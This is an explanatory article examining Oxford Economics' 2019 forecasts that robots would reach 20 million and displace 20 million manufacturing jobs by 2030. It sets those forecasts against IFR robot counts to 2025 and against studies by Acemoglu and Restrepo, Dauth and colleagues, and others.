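# Oxford Economics' 2019 report "How Robots Change the World": its forecasts for robots, jobs and GDP

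## The report, its authors and its main figures

Oxford Economics' *How Robots Change the World*, published on 26 June 2019, studies how factory robots affect employment and economic output, with global forecasts to 2030. Its main forecasts are that as many as 20 million industrial robots could be in use by 2030, that robots could eliminate up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by then, and that world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything economies produce in a year) would be $4.9 trillion higher in 2030 if factories installed robots faster than the firm expected.

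### Who wrote it and who paid for it

Oxford Economics sells economic forecasts, models and research to clients around the world, and is not part of the University of Oxford. On its website, the firm credits the report to two of its teams, Economic Consulting and Thought Leadership ("thought leadership" is research that a company publishes under its own name to show its expertise). The two people it presents there are James Lambert, who directs its economic consulting in Asia, and Edward Cone, the editorial director of Thought Leadership. AIwire's *Robots Take Aim at Low Wage Workers, 20M Job Losses by 2030* (2019) includes long passages of the report and parts of its foreword, which the chief executive, Adrian Cooper, wrote. In *AI and robots in 2025*, Lambert (2024) described the study as the joint work of the firm's technology specialists, economic-impact analysts, macroeconomic forecasters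 and city economists. He also named a co-author, Richard Holt, an expert on the economics of cities who died in 2024.

Oxford Economics names no client on its web page for the report, where it says it is "pleased to share the findings" with everyone interested. Lambert's account mentions only the firm's own staff. The firm does name sponsors of other work. Its web page for *Rybczynski prize-winning essay* (2020) includes a notice for a quantum computing study "Commissioned by IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits", and Robotics 24/7's *How Robots Change the World and What Automation Really Means For Jobs* (2019) describes another Oxford Economics report on automation, *The AI Paradox*, as a collaboration with the network equipment maker Cisco. So the firm most likely paid for the robot study itself. It still stood to gain from the attention, since it sells forecasts and Cone's clients in the technology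 practice include Google, IBM and SAP.

A journal version, also called *How robots change the world* (2019), ran in *Economic Outlook* with the same main figures. Cone, Holt and their colleague Michael Zielenziger then won the 2019/20 Rybczynski Prize with an essay on the research. The essay's abstract, on the Society of Professional Economists' *2019/20 Rybczynski Prize Essay* page, deals mostly with regional inequality and reports that lower-income areas have tended to lose twice as many jobs per robot as richer ones. The society gives the prize for the best piece of writing on economics, and its judges look for an important subject and an accessible style, so the award is little evidence of whether the forecasts will hold.

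### What the figures count

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, produces the standard yearly count of robots. Oxford Economics took its robot data from the IFR, according to *Where the Robots Will Land*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Müller (2025), in the IFR's yearbook *World Robotics 2025*, defines an *industrial robot* as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves in at least three axes and does industrial automation work. A welding arm on a car line meets this definition, but the IFR classes a wheeled cart that carries parts around a warehouse as a service robot. If someone mounts an arm on the cart, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot.

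*Installations* are the new industrial robots that factories put to work in a year. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2025) reports 542,076 for 2024. The *robot stock* is the number in use at a given date, which the IFR has to estimate outside Japan. As Müller explains, the IFR assumes that a robot works for 12 years and then leaves service immediately, so it adds up the last 12 years of installations. A robot installed in 2010 is therefore in the stock at the end of 2021 but not at the end of 2022. A factory that replaces ten worn-out robots with new ones adds ten installations but doesn't increase the stock.

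The *baseline forecast* is Oxford Economics' central projection of robot adoption to 2030. The firm compared it with a *faster-adoption scenario*, in which robot installations are 30% above the baseline by 2030.

A *displaced job* is a manufacturing job that would exist if the robots had not come. A factory that installs a robot arm and doesn't replace a retiring worker has displaced a job, even though nobody was dismissed. Factory employment could even grow while robots displace jobs, if it would have grown more without them. The firm's statement that manufacturing will be 8.5% smaller uses the same comparison. IndustryWeek's *Robots May Displace 20 Million Manufacturing Jobs by 2030* (2019), a Bloomberg story, describes the baseline as a sector in which "robots were not remaking the market". If 20 million jobs are 8.5% of the total, that robot-free sector would employ about 235 million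 people (own calculation).

The report's forecast of 20 million lost jobs covers manufacturing only. Lambert wrote in 2024 that Oxford Economics' quantitative analysis "was focused on hardware and industrial uses" and that it came out before the generative AI boom. Supply Chain Digest's *Supply Chain News* (2019) noted that the firm had left out software robots, and suggested they might affect service-heavy American states the way industrial robots affect manufacturing ones. The firm did discuss robots in services, such as baggage handling and bricklaying, but *Automation and inequality* (Dent-Spargo, 2019), a detailed summary of the study, reports that the range of service tasks makes job losses there hard to predict. AI comes into the study mainly as one reason why robots are becoming more capable, so TechRepublic's *Robots will kill 20m manufacturing jobs by 2030* was too broad in attributing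 the losses to "artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning, and robotics".

### The headline figures

| Figure | Amount | Status | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use when the study came out | 2.25 million | Existing stock | Oxford Economics |
| Robots in use by 2030 | Up to 20 million | Projection of current trends, probably the baseline | Oxford Economics |
| Robots in use in China by 2030 | Up to 14 million | Same projection | Oxford Economics |
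| Manufacturing jobs displaced by each new robot | 1.6 on average | Estimate from past data | AIwire |
| Manufacturing jobs displaced by 2030 | Up to 20 million, or 8.5% of manufacturing employment | Baseline | Oxford Economics, IndustryWeek |
| Extra world GDP in 2030 | $4.9 trillion, or 5.3% | Faster-adoption scenario only | AIwire |

The GDP figure is the easiest to misuse. It is the difference between the baseline and a faster-adoption scenario with 30% more robot installations, so it does not measure robots' total contribution to the economy. It often appears beside the 20 million lost jobs, as the benefit and harm of the same robots, but the jobs figure is for the baseline. In the faster-adoption scenario, job losses would exceed 20 million by the firm's own jobs-per-robot estimate.

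Part of the confusion may come from how the firm shortened its own result. In the passage that AIwire quotes, the gain depends on raising installations "to 30 percent above the baseline forecast by 2030". The abstract of the journal version shortens this to "a 30% rise in robot installations by 2030", which a reader could easily take as a rise from the 2019 level. *Where the Robots Will Land* made a larger error and tied the gain to robots replacing 30% of the industrialized workforce.

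The figure 20 million appears in two of the report's forecasts, once for robots and once for jobs. The match is a coincidence. If each robot displaces 1.6 workers, there is no reason for the totals to be equal, but some journalists merged them. Juárez's (2019) *The robots, on the hunt for work*, published in a fashion-industry journal, said that robots could take over 20 million jobs and thereby "become 8.5% of the global productive force". The 8.5% is the share of human jobs displaced, not robots' share of the workforce. Design & Development Today's *Robots Could Replace 20M Manufacturing Jobs by 2030* started instead from 20 million robots and called them "enough to replace 8.5 percent of the global manufacturing workforce", as though each robot replaced exactly one worker. Fox Business' *Robots could take 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030, report claims* kept robots and jobs separate but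 wrote "at least 20 million" robots where Oxford Economics had written "as many as".

### From robots to jobs and GDP

The report's forecasts for jobs and GDP both start from the number of robots. For the jobs forecast, Oxford Economics compared past robot investment with manufacturing employment and found that each new robot displaces 1.6 workers on average.

The report links robots to GDP through productivity. The firm estimated that when the number of robots per manufacturing worker rises by 1%, output per worker across the whole workforce rises by 0.1%. It then simulated faster robot adoption in its Global Economic Model, a computer model of linked national economies, to estimate world GDP. The firm calls the resulting gain in output and income the "robotics dividend".

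The dividend also affects employment. As Supply Chain Digest summarizes the argument, robots make goods cheaper to produce, and lower prices leave consumers with more to spend, which supports jobs elsewhere. Oxford Economics concluded that new jobs appear "at a rate comparable to the pace of job destruction". The 20 million figure is therefore a forecast of gross job losses in manufacturing, not of how many more people will be out of work in 2030.

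The job-loss forecast depends heavily on the robot forecast. According to Prolific London, Oxford Economics estimated that robots had displaced around 1.7 million manufacturing jobs since 2000, including 550,000 in China, 400,000 in Europe and 260,000 in the United States. Its forecast for 2030 is nearly twelve times as large. Because the estimate of 1.6 jobs lost per robot comes from past data, most of that increase has to come from the expected surge in robots. For every million robots by which the world falls short of the forecast, 1.6 million fewer jobs would be displaced. The GDP gain depends less directly on the robot forecast, because the firm defined it relative to the baseline. But the $4.9 trillion figure assumes 30% more installations than the baseline, so a world that falls short of the baseline would be even further from that scenario.

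The report's figures are not fully consistent, however. If the stock grows from 2.25 million to 20 million robots, the world gains 17.75 million. At 1.6 jobs per robot, that would displace about 28 million jobs, well above the firm's figure of 20 million (own calculation).

China may explain the gap. Fox Business quotes a sentence from the report in which China has "close to eight million industrial robots in use" by 2030 if investment keeps growing on its current path. Supply Chain Digest quotes a very similar sentence with "as many as 14 million", the number on the firm's website. The job figures fit eight million better. AIwire puts China's expected losses at about 12 million jobs, and China had some 450,000 robots at the time, about a fifth of the world's total. At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, growth from there to 8 million robots would eliminate about 12 million jobs. Growth to 14 million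 would eliminate almost 22 million, which is more than the forecast for the whole world.

If China has 8 million robots in 2030 and the rest of the world has the 6 million implied by the headline figures, the world total is 14 million and about 19 million jobs are displaced, close to the published forecast (own calculations). The job forecast would then rest on a baseline of roughly 14 million robots, and the 20 million figure would be a higher case. Alternatively, the firm may have kept 14 million robots for China and assumed that each one displaces fewer workers there, given that the prize essay's abstract describes the research as covering "a range of advanced economies". Either assumption would roughly reconcile the numbers, but the first puts the 2030 robot count at about 14 million and the second at about 20 million.

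## The forecast of 20 million robots and the count so far

Oxford Economics gave three reasons for expecting faster growth in robot numbers: robots were becoming cheaper than human workers, they were becoming more capable, and demand for manufactured goods was rising, with China investing heavily to meet it.

Supply Chain Digest quotes Oxford Economics' finding that the average price of a robot fell by 11% between 2011 and 2016. That is only about 2.3% a year (own calculation), so the firm's cost argument depends heavily on rising wages. Excerpts reprinted in Asian Robotics Review's *Three Trends in Global Robotics* say that unit labour costs in Chinese manufacturing (wages per unit of output) had risen by more than 65% since 2008. The reprint also includes a much bolder forecast from the investment firm ARK, which expected robot prices to fall by 50–60% and yearly sales to reach 3.4 million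 by 2025. Factories installed a little over 600,000 robots that year.

The second reason is that robots are becoming more capable. They are smaller, quicker to install and more sensitive to their surroundings, and they use AI to learn from their own experience and from other robots' data. Oxford Economics thought these improvements were taking robots beyond car plants. High-tech manufacturers accounted for 31% of new installations in 2016, up from 21% in 2000. This part of the argument has held up well. In the *Foreword* to the IFR's 2025 yearbook, Scheuter (2025) reports that electronics makers installed 128,899 robots in 2024, slightly more than the car industry's 126,088.

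The third reason centred on China, which had become the world's largest car-making site and a major producer of electronics, batteries and semiconductors, all industries that use many robots. China already had a fifth of the world's robot stock, up from 0.1% in 2000, and about one in three new robots went there. The firm also argued that China had few robots for the size of its workforce, so it had room for many more.

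### China's robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The IFR's figure for China fell from 470 for 2023 to 166 for 2024, although China added robots in between, because the 2024 figure is based on a higher count of workers.

ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from the IFR's numbers. A stock of 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 imply about 37 million manufacturing workers. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people in the sector. The IFR had apparently used a series from the Chinese statistical yearbook that covers only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy, and so missed most of the private sector.

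The IFR at first repeated the problem for 2024, when Scheuter reported a density of 567. It then switched to updated Chinese labour data and now gives 166, which it describes as 17% higher than a year earlier. That puts the comparable figure for 2023 at about 142, not 470 (own calculation).

Oxford Economics' report put China at 68 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 303 in Japan and 631 in South Korea. With roughly 450,000 robots in China, a density of 68 implies no more than about 66 million workers (own calculation), so the firm's density figure was probably too high as well. If so, China had even more room for robots than the firm thought, which strengthens its argument.

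### How fast the stock would have to grow

The starting figure of 2.25 million robots most likely describes 2018. Tech Brew's *Here's a Comprehensive Report on the Robotization of Our World* (2019) dates the start of the threefold growth to 1999. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) usually publishes its yearbook in September, so in June 2019 its latest full-year figures were for 2017, and Supply Chain Dive cites sales data from the study for that year. The IFR's *World Robotics 2024 Industrial Robots* (2024) reports that the stock grew by 12% a year from 2018 to 2023, when China's 1.76 million robots made up 41% of it. These figures imply about 4.3 million robots in 2023 and 2.4 million at the end of 2018 (own calculation), slightly more than the starting figure. Oxford Economics probably estimated the 2.25 million itself, before the IFR had finished its count for 2018.

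To grow from 2.25 million at the end of 2018 to 20 million at the end of 2030, the number of robots would have to rise by 20% a year, or 18% if counted from the end of 2017. The earlier tripling over two decades required less than 6% a year. Growth had sped up by the time of the report: the stock had more than doubled since 2010, and Supply Chain 24/7 repeats the firm's finding that factories had installed as many robots in the previous four years as in the eight before. But doubling in eight years is only 9% a year, about half the rate required to reach the forecast over twelve years (own calculations).

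### Eight million or 14 million robots in China

Oxford Economics gave two figures for China's robot stock in 2030, 14 million and "close to eight million". Both depend on investment continuing along its current path. Adrian Cooper used the higher figure in the foreword. Fox Business reported both in the week the study came out, so the lower figure isn't a later correction.

The robot and job forecasts may belong to two different scenarios. RealClearPolicy's *Automation, Jobs and Productivity* (2019), by Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, mentions a "high-investment scenario" in which as many as 30 million manufacturing jobs disappear. Growth to 20 million robots implies a similar loss of 28 million jobs, so the 20 million figure, including China's 14 million, could come from that scenario. The forecast of just over 11 million jobs lost in China, reported in The Recycler's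 *China robots* (2019), would then belong to the lower scenario with eight million robots.

This would explain the numbers, but Orrell's article is not very reliable. It describes China's 14 million robots as 20% of the global total, when 14 million out of 20 million is 70%. Fox Business and Asian Robotics Review both printed the two figures without explaining the difference. The two-scenario reading is more likely, but it is still an inference.

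Neither figure fits well with the firm's comparison to Europe. Oxford Economics wrote that with close to eight million robots, China's density would approach the European Union's average. The IFR's revised figures imply that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers. At the EU's 2024 density of 231 robots per 10,000 workers, China would have 2.8 million robots. Eight million would mean a density of about 655, and 14 million would mean almost 1,150, close to the 1,220 of South Korea, the most automated country (own calculations). Density in Western Europe is rising by only 3% a year, so China could well catch up with the EU by 2030 with fewer than four million robots.

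### The count to the end of 2025

The world had 5 million factory robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (24 September 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 354,000 of them went to China. The federation had counted 2.027 million robots in China at the end of 2024, so China had at most 2.38 million a year later.

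The table compares the IFR's count with two paths of steady growth from 2.25 million robots in 2018. One leads to the headline forecast of 20 million, and the other to 14 million, the worldwide total if China has eight million robots and the rest of the world has six million. We calculated all the figures on the two paths and the IFR-based figures for 2018 and 2023.

| End of year | Steady path to 20 million | Steady path to 14 million | IFR count |
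|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.25 million | 2.25 million | About 2.4 million |
| 2023 | 5.6 million | 4.8 million | About 4.3 million |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 5.6 million | 4.66 million |
| 2025 | 8.1 million | 6.5 million | 5.0 million |

The stock of robots started slightly above both paths and has fallen well below them. Oxford Economics didn't necessarily expect steady growth, so a slow start would be compatible with its forecast if a surge followed. But the stock would now have to grow 32% a year to get from 5 million to 20 million in five years, and 23% a year to reach even 14 million (own calculations).

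China accounted for nearly all the growth in robot installations in 2025. Factories elsewhere installed about 248,000 robots that year, up from about 247,000 in 2024 (own calculation). Japan's installations fell by 19% in 2025 and Germany's by 8%, while South Korea's have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019.

### How many robots there could be by 2030

The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations grow at a constant percentage rate from 2026 to 2030, they will reach about 864,000 in 2030 and total about 3.8 million over the five years. Adding all of them to the 5 million robots already in use gives 8.8 million (own calculation).

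That is an upper limit, because it assumes that no robot leaves service. Under the IFR's 12-year rule, every robot installed from 2014 to 2018 drops out of the count by the end of 2030. In *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) calculated that the IFR's figures implied that 4–7% of the stock was retired each year between 1993 and 2019. At those rates, the world would have 6.8–7.6 million robots in 2030 (own calculation), about a third of the headline forecast and half of the lower one.

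The 12-year rule is a rough assumption. Müller mentions a pilot study from 2000 that put the average service life closer to 15 years, but also expects some of today's low-cost robots to last less than five. A longer life would keep robots from 2011 to 2013 in the count, but factories installed far fewer robots in those years than they do now. The change could add several hundred thousand robots to the stock, while the shortfall against the forecast is more than 11 million.

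The IFR's forecasts could also be too low. They are based on economic conditions, technological progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national robotics associations. However, robot makers have little reason to understate their own market. ABI Research's *Chinese Industrial Robot Makers Challenge Giants as Market Rockets to 649,000 Units* (2025) gives a lower forecast of 649,000 shipments in 2030, although its count for 2024 was also lower than the IFR's. For the world to reach 20 million robots, factories would have to install an average of at least 3 million a year from 2026 to 2030, five times as many as in 2025 (own calculation).

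### Oxford Economics' own verdict

In December 2024, Lambert reviewed the report for Oxford Economics and wrote that its "prediction of rapid robotics adoption in manufacturing was on target". Lambert's evidence was that robot density had surged since the pandemic, particularly in China and South Korea, and that the use of collaborative robots, which work alongside people, had expanded. The review ends by describing a world economy shaped by better robots "ahead of schedule", but it doesn't compare the 20 million forecast with a robot count.

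The latest yearly count available then was about 4.3 million robots at the end of 2023, about a quarter below the 5.6 million needed by that point for steady growth towards 20 million. Density was also a poor measure. China's published density had risen almost sevenfold, from 68 in Oxford Economics' report to 470, while its number of robots had grown only about fourfold (own calculation). The rest of the apparent rise came from a smaller count of workers, which the IFR has since replaced.

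Lambert had a better case on China, at least if the forecast was eight million. ProcessOnline's *World robot utilisation up 12%* gives China about 783,000 robots in 2019, up 21%, so it had about 650,000 in 2018. To reach eight million by 2030, China needed growth of 23% a year from 2018 (own calculation), and it managed 22% a year up to 2023. Judged by that average alone, the lower forecast still looked on target in 2024. But growth had already slowed to 17% in 2023, and it was about 15% in 2024 and at most 17% in 2025. China would now need 27% a year to reach eight million by 2030, and about 43% to reach 14 million (own calculations).

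The firm was also right about the general direction. It predicted that the stock of robots would multiply faster than in the previous two decades, and the stock has more than doubled in seven years. It expected China to pull further ahead, and China's share of the world's robots rose from a fifth to 43.5% by the end of 2024. In 2025, 59% of new robots went there. These predictions were useful in 2019, even though their numbers were much too high.

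Lambert also claimed that robots had spread into services, where they now deliver groceries and help care for elderly people. An International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release on Business Wire reports sales of almost 200,000 professional service robots in 2024, up 9%, and an IFR (2026) headline announces a further rise of 24%. These figures support Lambert's claim too, but they don't count toward the forecast of 20 million, which covers only industrial robots.

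### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the most plausible source of a late surge in robot numbers. They could in principle take over factory work without a new production line built around them, and Lambert admitted that the firm had underestimated how quickly AI would mature and feed back into robotics. The IFR already counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot, so it might also count many factory humanoids.

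China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 shifts AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Swissnex's *The Shape of Things to Come* describes Chinese humanoids performing backflips and a kung fu routine on national television in February 2026, but a rehearsed routine is weak evidence that a machine can work a full shift on an assembly line. The IFR's list of trends for 2026, reported in ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, includes the need for humanoids to prove their reliability and efficiency.

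Even very optimistic forecasts of humanoid numbers tend to be for dates well past 2030. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects 302 million humanoids in China by 2050, according to China Daily. AI may improve faster than the IFR's experts expect, though they already allow for better AI and machine vision in their forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029. For humanoids to close the gap between 8.8 million robots and 20 million, manufacturers would have to build more than 11 million of them for factories by the end of 2030. Spread over the four years from 2027, that is about 2.8 million a year, more than four times the number of industrial robots of all kinds that factories installed in 2025 (own calculation).

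## How robots were converted into 20 million lost jobs

Oxford Economics turned its robot forecast into a jobs forecast by multiplying the number of new robots by 1.6, its estimate of how many manufacturing workers each one displaces on average. Robots are now spreading much more slowly than the firm expected. At this pace, each new robot would have to displace at least three workers on average for the total to reach 20 million by 2030 (own calculation).

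### Where the 1.6 comes from

The firm based its estimate on econometrics, which uses statistics to separate the effect of one factor from other changes happening at the same time. Prolific London says the study covered "major economies". According to Business Insider India's *Robots are on their way to taking 20 million manufacturing jobs* (2019), the firm used the IFR's robot counts and concentrated on countries that together had more than 90% of robot installations, including the EU's members, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. But the prize essay's abstract, published by the Society of Professional Economists, mentions only advanced economies, so China may have been in the robot data but not in the calculation that produced the 1.6 figure.

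Dent-Spargo reports that the estimate covers robots installed since 2004. The period it covers probably ends between 2014, the last year of IFR data that Business Insider India mentions, and 2016, the date Supply Chain Dive gives for the job losses in China. Most robots now working in Chinese factories arrived later.

A robot displaces 1.3 workers in its first year, and the figure rises to 1.6 as companies learn how to use the machine. Press accounts of the study don't include a margin of error for either number, or an explanation of how the firm separated robots from other causes of factory job losses, such as competition from imports. The jobs forecast is proportional to the 1.6 estimate, so if the true average were 1.3, the forecast would be about 23% too high (own calculation).

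### Poorer and richer regions

Within the same country, a new robot displaces an average of 2.2 manufacturing workers in lower-income regions and 1.3 in higher-income ones. This 1.3 is unrelated to the first-year figure. If these two groups cover every region, the overall average implies that about a third of the robots went to lower-income regions (own calculation).

Oxford Economics attributed the gap between lower-income and higher-income regions to skills. It used the UK Labour Force Survey, in which machine operatives and workers in elementary jobs make up about 33% of the manufacturing workforce in lower-income regions and 22% in higher-income ones. Poorer regions had competed for factories by offering cheap labour, so they ended up with simpler work that is easier to automate. According to RealClearPolicy's summary of the argument, richer regions have more of the people who manage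 production.

This explanation fits the British figures but probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The share of workers in easily automated jobs is 1.5 times as high in the poorer regions, while the number of jobs lost per robot is 1.7 times as high (own calculations).

### The losses since 2000

Oxford Economics estimated that robots had displaced 1.7 million manufacturing jobs since 2000. China, Europe and the United States accounted for 1.21 million of them, and the rest of the world for about 490,000.

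The firm apparently applied its multiplier to the growth in the robot stock. Dent-Spargo reports that the United States and Europe together added 370,000 robots to their stock after 2000. The firm's estimate of 660,000 jobs lost there comes to 1.8 per additional robot (own calculation), close to the average of 1.6. The losses would have been much larger if the firm had counted every installation, including new robots that replaced old ones.

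These figures count displaced jobs, so they don't show how total factory employment changed. Supply Chain Dive missed this and wrote that China had "550,000 fewer people working in the sector". Business Insider India appears to make a different mistake, blaming robots for the loss of 5 million American factory jobs since 2000. Oxford Economics estimated that robots displaced 260,000, about a twentieth as many.

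The forecast that manufacturing employment will be 8.5% smaller is also relative to a future without the robots. For example, if factories worldwide employed 210 million people in 2019 and would employ 235 million in 2030 without the robots, losing the forecast 20 million jobs would still leave manufacturing employment 5 million higher than in 2019.

### The forecast by country

AIwire reports expected losses by 2030 of about 12 million jobs in China, close to 2 million in the EU and roughly 1.7 million in the United States. The last column of the table shows how many additional robots each region's loss would require at 1.6 jobs lost per robot.

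| Region | Jobs displaced since 2000 | Jobs displaced by 2030 (forecast) | Additional robots required (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 550,000 | About 12 million | 7.5 million |
| Europe (EU in the forecast) | 400,000 | Close to 2 million | 1.25 million |
| United States | 260,000 | About 1.7 million | 1.1 million |
| Rest of the world (own calculation) | 490,000 | About 4.3 million | 2.7 million |
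| World | 1.7 million | Up to 20 million | 12.5 million |

RealClearPolicy reports that China would lose close to 14 million jobs. It probably confused jobs with the 14 million robots in the headline forecast, because at Oxford Economics' own rate that many robots would displace far more than 14 million workers.

The table shows that the forecast was also too high outside China. To meet it, those countries would need to add about 5 million robots over the 12 years to 2030, or some 420,000 a year. Their factories installed about 248,000 in 2025, and some of those only replaced old machines.

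### Why the job and robot forecasts don't match

At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, the headline robot forecast implies about 28 million lost jobs, rather than the report's 20 million. Oxford Economics most likely based its jobs forecast on a smaller forecast of 14–15 million robots worldwide, including about eight million in China. This is a reconstruction from published figures, and the firm may have calculated the losses differently.

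Alternatively, the firm may have kept the 20 million robots and assumed that each would displace fewer workers. The average would have to be about 1.1 jobs per robot, which is less than the firm's estimate for a robot's first year. For China alone it would have to be 0.9 (own calculations). But the firm's figures for the past imply a much higher rate in China. At 1.6 jobs per robot, 550,000 lost jobs correspond to about 340,000 robots, which is plausible for 2016 because China had some 450,000 by the time of the report. Even if all 450,000 were at work in 2016, the rate would be 1.2. The firm would have needed a reason to expect a sharp fall in the rate, and its published arguments don't provide one.

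The smaller number of jobs lost to each robot in its first year doesn't explain the difference either. If the number of robots grew steadily to 20 million, about 3.3 million of them would be in their first year in 2030. Counting those at 1.3 jobs each lowers the total by only a million (own calculation).

Under the smaller robot forecast, growth to 14 million robots would displace about 19 million more jobs, or 20.5 million including the 1.7 million lost before the report. Both figures are close to 20 million, so this forecast is consistent with the report's total whether or not that total includes the earlier losses.

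### The estimate applied to actual robot numbers

The robot stock grew by about 2.75 million between the firm's starting point and the end of 2025. At 1.6 jobs per robot, that growth would have displaced 4.4 million manufacturing jobs. The next table applies the firm's three multipliers to that growth, to an upper limit of 8.8 million robots in 2030 based on the IFR's forecasts, and to the headline forecast of 20 million robots.

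| Jobs displaced per robot | By the end of 2025 | By 2030, with 8.8 million robots | By 2030, with 20 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (higher-income regions) | 3.6 million | 8.5 million | 23 million |
| 1.6 (average) | 4.4 million | 10.5 million | 28 million |
| 2.2 (lower-income regions) | 6.1 million | 14.4 million | 39 million |

These are all our own calculations, made by applying the firm's method to better robot numbers. Nobody has counted the actual jobs lost. The 10.5 million is an upper limit, and allowing for normal retirements of old robots would lower it to 7.3–8.6 million. Even if every new robot were installed where it displaced 2.2 workers, the total would stay well below 20 million.

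### What other economists have found

The best-known independent estimate is higher than Oxford Economics' own. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. The IFR doesn't count robots by commuting zone, so they predicted each area's exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry)

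If a tenth of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers, car production adds 10 robots per 1,000 workers to the area's exposure. Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked whether employment and wages did worse in the more exposed areas.

A factory may buy robots because business is booming, and may hire more people for the same reason. To keep booms in particular American industries from distorting the result, the study measured the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. Shocks that hit the same industry on both continents could still distort it. But the areas exposed to robots had not followed a different trend from other areas between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread widely, and the car industry alone did not account for the findings.

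Each additional robot in a commuting zone reduced employment there by about six workers. That figure includes jobs lost in local shops, construction and services because factory workers had less to spend. The national effect was smaller, about 3.3 workers per robot, because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and shared in the profits.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 3.3 counts jobs lost across the whole economy, while Oxford Economics' 1.6 covers manufacturing only. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the firm's estimate is too low, although applying it could produce a total of 20 million lost jobs by 2030. It also comes from one country with few robots at the time. It does support the firm's basic claim that robots displaced factory workers, since the losses were largest in manufacturing.

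Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used much the same method for Germany from 1994 to 2014 but found no overall loss of jobs. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records let them follow individual workers from job to job. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, though the displacement effect was only about half as large as in the American study, and new jobs in services, especially services to other businesses, fully made up for the loss.

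In the German records, workers already in the factories tended to stay with their employer and move to new tasks, often with better pay. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. Factory jobs can therefore disappear without dismissals. But workers who did have to leave their plant or industry fared worse than the average and lost a good deal of income.

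Dauth and colleagues found more displacement where unions were weak. That suggests another possible reason for the gap between rich and poor regions, which Oxford Economics explained by skills. They found little difference between workers with and without a university-level education. Workers' tasks mattered more: managers and technical scientists gained, while machine operators and others in routine work did worse. This fits Oxford Economics' point about machine operatives, but not a simple division between educated and uneducated workers.

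Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels took a third approach in 2018, comparing industries across countries. They found that robots raised productivity without affecting total employment, as Dauth and colleagues report, though they did find losses among low-skilled workers. These studies disagree mostly about whether other jobs replace the ones that robots displace. The American and German studies, like Oxford Economics, found that robots reduce factory jobs, though the size of the effect varies a lot from country to country.

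### Does the estimate hold for China?

That variation is a serious problem for the forecast, because China accounts for about 60% of the expected losses. Although the United States and Germany are both rich countries with large car industries, a robot had about twice the effect on manufacturing jobs in one as in the other. An average from mostly advanced economies could easily be wrong by a similar factor for China.

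The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment*, a study of thirteen countries, found that robots replace workers much more in countries with weak innovation capabilities, and may complement workers in countries with strong ones. The difference was greatest in high-tech electronics, one of the main industries that use robots in China. The effect of each robot on jobs in China would then depend on how innovative Chinese manufacturers are, and could shrink as they become more innovative.

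Supply Chain Dive mentions a survey by the China Development Research Foundation in which selected companies had cut their workforces by 30–40% after automating. These cuts are weak evidence for a multiplier well above 1.6. The survey figure doesn't include the number of robots, and companies that automate can take business from competitors, so job losses at selected firms are a poor guide to losses across manufacturing.

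China's ageing population could reduce the number of jobs lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in earlier work that Europe adopted robots faster than the United States largely because its population was ageing faster. If Chinese factories buy robots because they can't find enough young workers, some of those robots will fill jobs that would have stayed vacant, so they won't displace anyone by Oxford Economics' definition.

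The effect may also change as robots become common. The first robots usually go where they save the most labour, so later ones may save less, although more capable machines could save more. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that the effect on jobs and wages could change as robots spread, according to MIT Sloan. Oxford Economics forecast that the number of robots worldwide would grow from 2.25 million to at least 14 million, far outside the range of its data. The average of 1.6 jobs per robot is reasonable for the past, but applying it to China in 2030 is mostly an assumption.

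### The Robot Vulnerability Index

Oxford Economics built a Robot Vulnerability Index to compare the risk to regions within seven countries: Australia, Japan and South Korea, the United States, and three in Europe (France, Germany and the UK). Vision Systems Design's *Oxford Economics study on robotics and industrial automation* (2019) lists the index's three indicators as dependence on manufacturing jobs, current use of robots in manufacturing, and the productivity of the manufacturing workforce. A region is more vulnerable if it has many factory jobs, few robots and low productivity.

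The South China Morning Post's *Robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030* reports that Cumbria is probably the worst-hit region in the UK and that London is among the less affected places. The index ranks regions but doesn't estimate how many jobs each would lose. InnovationMap, a Houston business site, notes that Texas came third among American states with a score of 0.50, but that the report doesn't estimate how many jobs the state would lose. The index doesn't cover China, where most of the forecast losses are.

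### The later study of American occupations

Oxford Economics has since published a study of more than 800 American occupations by its senior economist Nico Palesch. He looked at what people do in each occupation and whether technology to do it is already on sale, and found that about a fifth of American jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation over the next two decades. CBS News reported the findings in *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation* on 17 February 2026 (date from Ground News, 2026).

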